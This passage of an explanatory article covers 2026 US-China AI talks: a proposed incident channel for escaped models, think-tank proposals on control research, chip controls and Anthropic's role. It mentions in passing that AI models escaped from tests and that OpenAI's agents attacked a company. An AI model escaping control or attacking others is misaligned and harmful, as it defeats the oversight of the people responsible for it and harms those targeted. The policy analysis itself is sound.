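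For the channel to work, though, the company has to notice the escape and tell its government, the government has to decide to warn China, and someone in Beijing has to answer and believe the warning. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of mid-November, public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The 1963 hotline agreement, by contrast, specified even the teleprinters. It is also unclear which incidents would have to be reported. For example, the published terms don't settle whether Washington would have to tell China about a case like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked an American company.

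A government may also stay silent about an escaped model because a warning would reveal to its rival how capable the model is and how badly its maker contained it. Earlier crisis lines between the two countries have a mixed record. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

The Center for American Progress had proposed five results for the September talks and the summit that followed. By the end of November the two governments had announced one of them and parts of others:

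| Proposal | What the governments had announced |
|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns | An incident channel, with few details |
| A shared definition of a "genuine security threat" | Nothing |
| A working group on pacing, with a date to meet | A general dialogue on risks and benefits |
| A joint declaration that alignment and control research should be public | Nothing, though Bessent expected to exchange testing practices |
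| A joint presidential statement on loss of control and pacing | Separate summaries that mention neither |

Sharing safety research might have been the easiest of the steps the talks haven't produced. The think tank argues that a country gains no lasting advantage by keeping better methods for controlling AI to itself, because a rival without them is more likely to build something dangerous. It thinks the United States might want to publish some of this research even if China published nothing. That would require no trust or inspections and wouldn't affect the chip controls.

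The five proposals together would still be far from a verified slowdown. They contain no limit on compute or the speed of AI research, and no right to inspect a laboratory. They would mainly establish what both governments consider dangerous, which negotiators would need to know before they could draft a limit.

### Rivalry, Anthropic and the result

The talks are good evidence that the United States and China can agree on at least some things about AI while they compete over it. The two countries reached their September agreement the same month American agencies accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. Their presidents discussed AI safety on the day a new chip restriction took effect.

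It is much harder to tell whether the chip controls slowed the talks. The controls were in force both when the Geneva dialogue lapsed and when the new one began, so their existence alone can't explain the difference. By 2026, AI models had also become much better at hacking, some had escaped from tests, and Trump and Xi had planned four meetings in a year, mostly because of trade. Any of these changes could have led officials to resume talks. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think the latest chip restrictions will test the improvement in relations, so their effect may not have appeared yet.

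Anthropic's influence is even harder to find. Amodei's September essay didn't start the talks, since Bessent was already describing an agenda for them in August, and it didn't stop them. The essay could have made Chinese officials less willing to discuss pacing, but the American government's position is enough to explain why pacing is missing from the summaries. Bessent had ruled out a pause two weeks before the talks, and Trump didn't want new guardrails. The public record doesn't show that the United States ever asked China to slow down.

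The result also fits what both Anthropic and its critics expected. Amodei thought narrow agreements were possible while the chip controls stayed in place, and Thorbecke thought the two governments could usefully exchange information.

A request for a major concession would better test whether Amodei or his critics are right. If Washington proposed a verified limit and Beijing accepted it with the chip controls still in force, that would support Amodei's approach. If Beijing agreed to negotiate only after Washington offered to ease the controls, his critics would have the better case.
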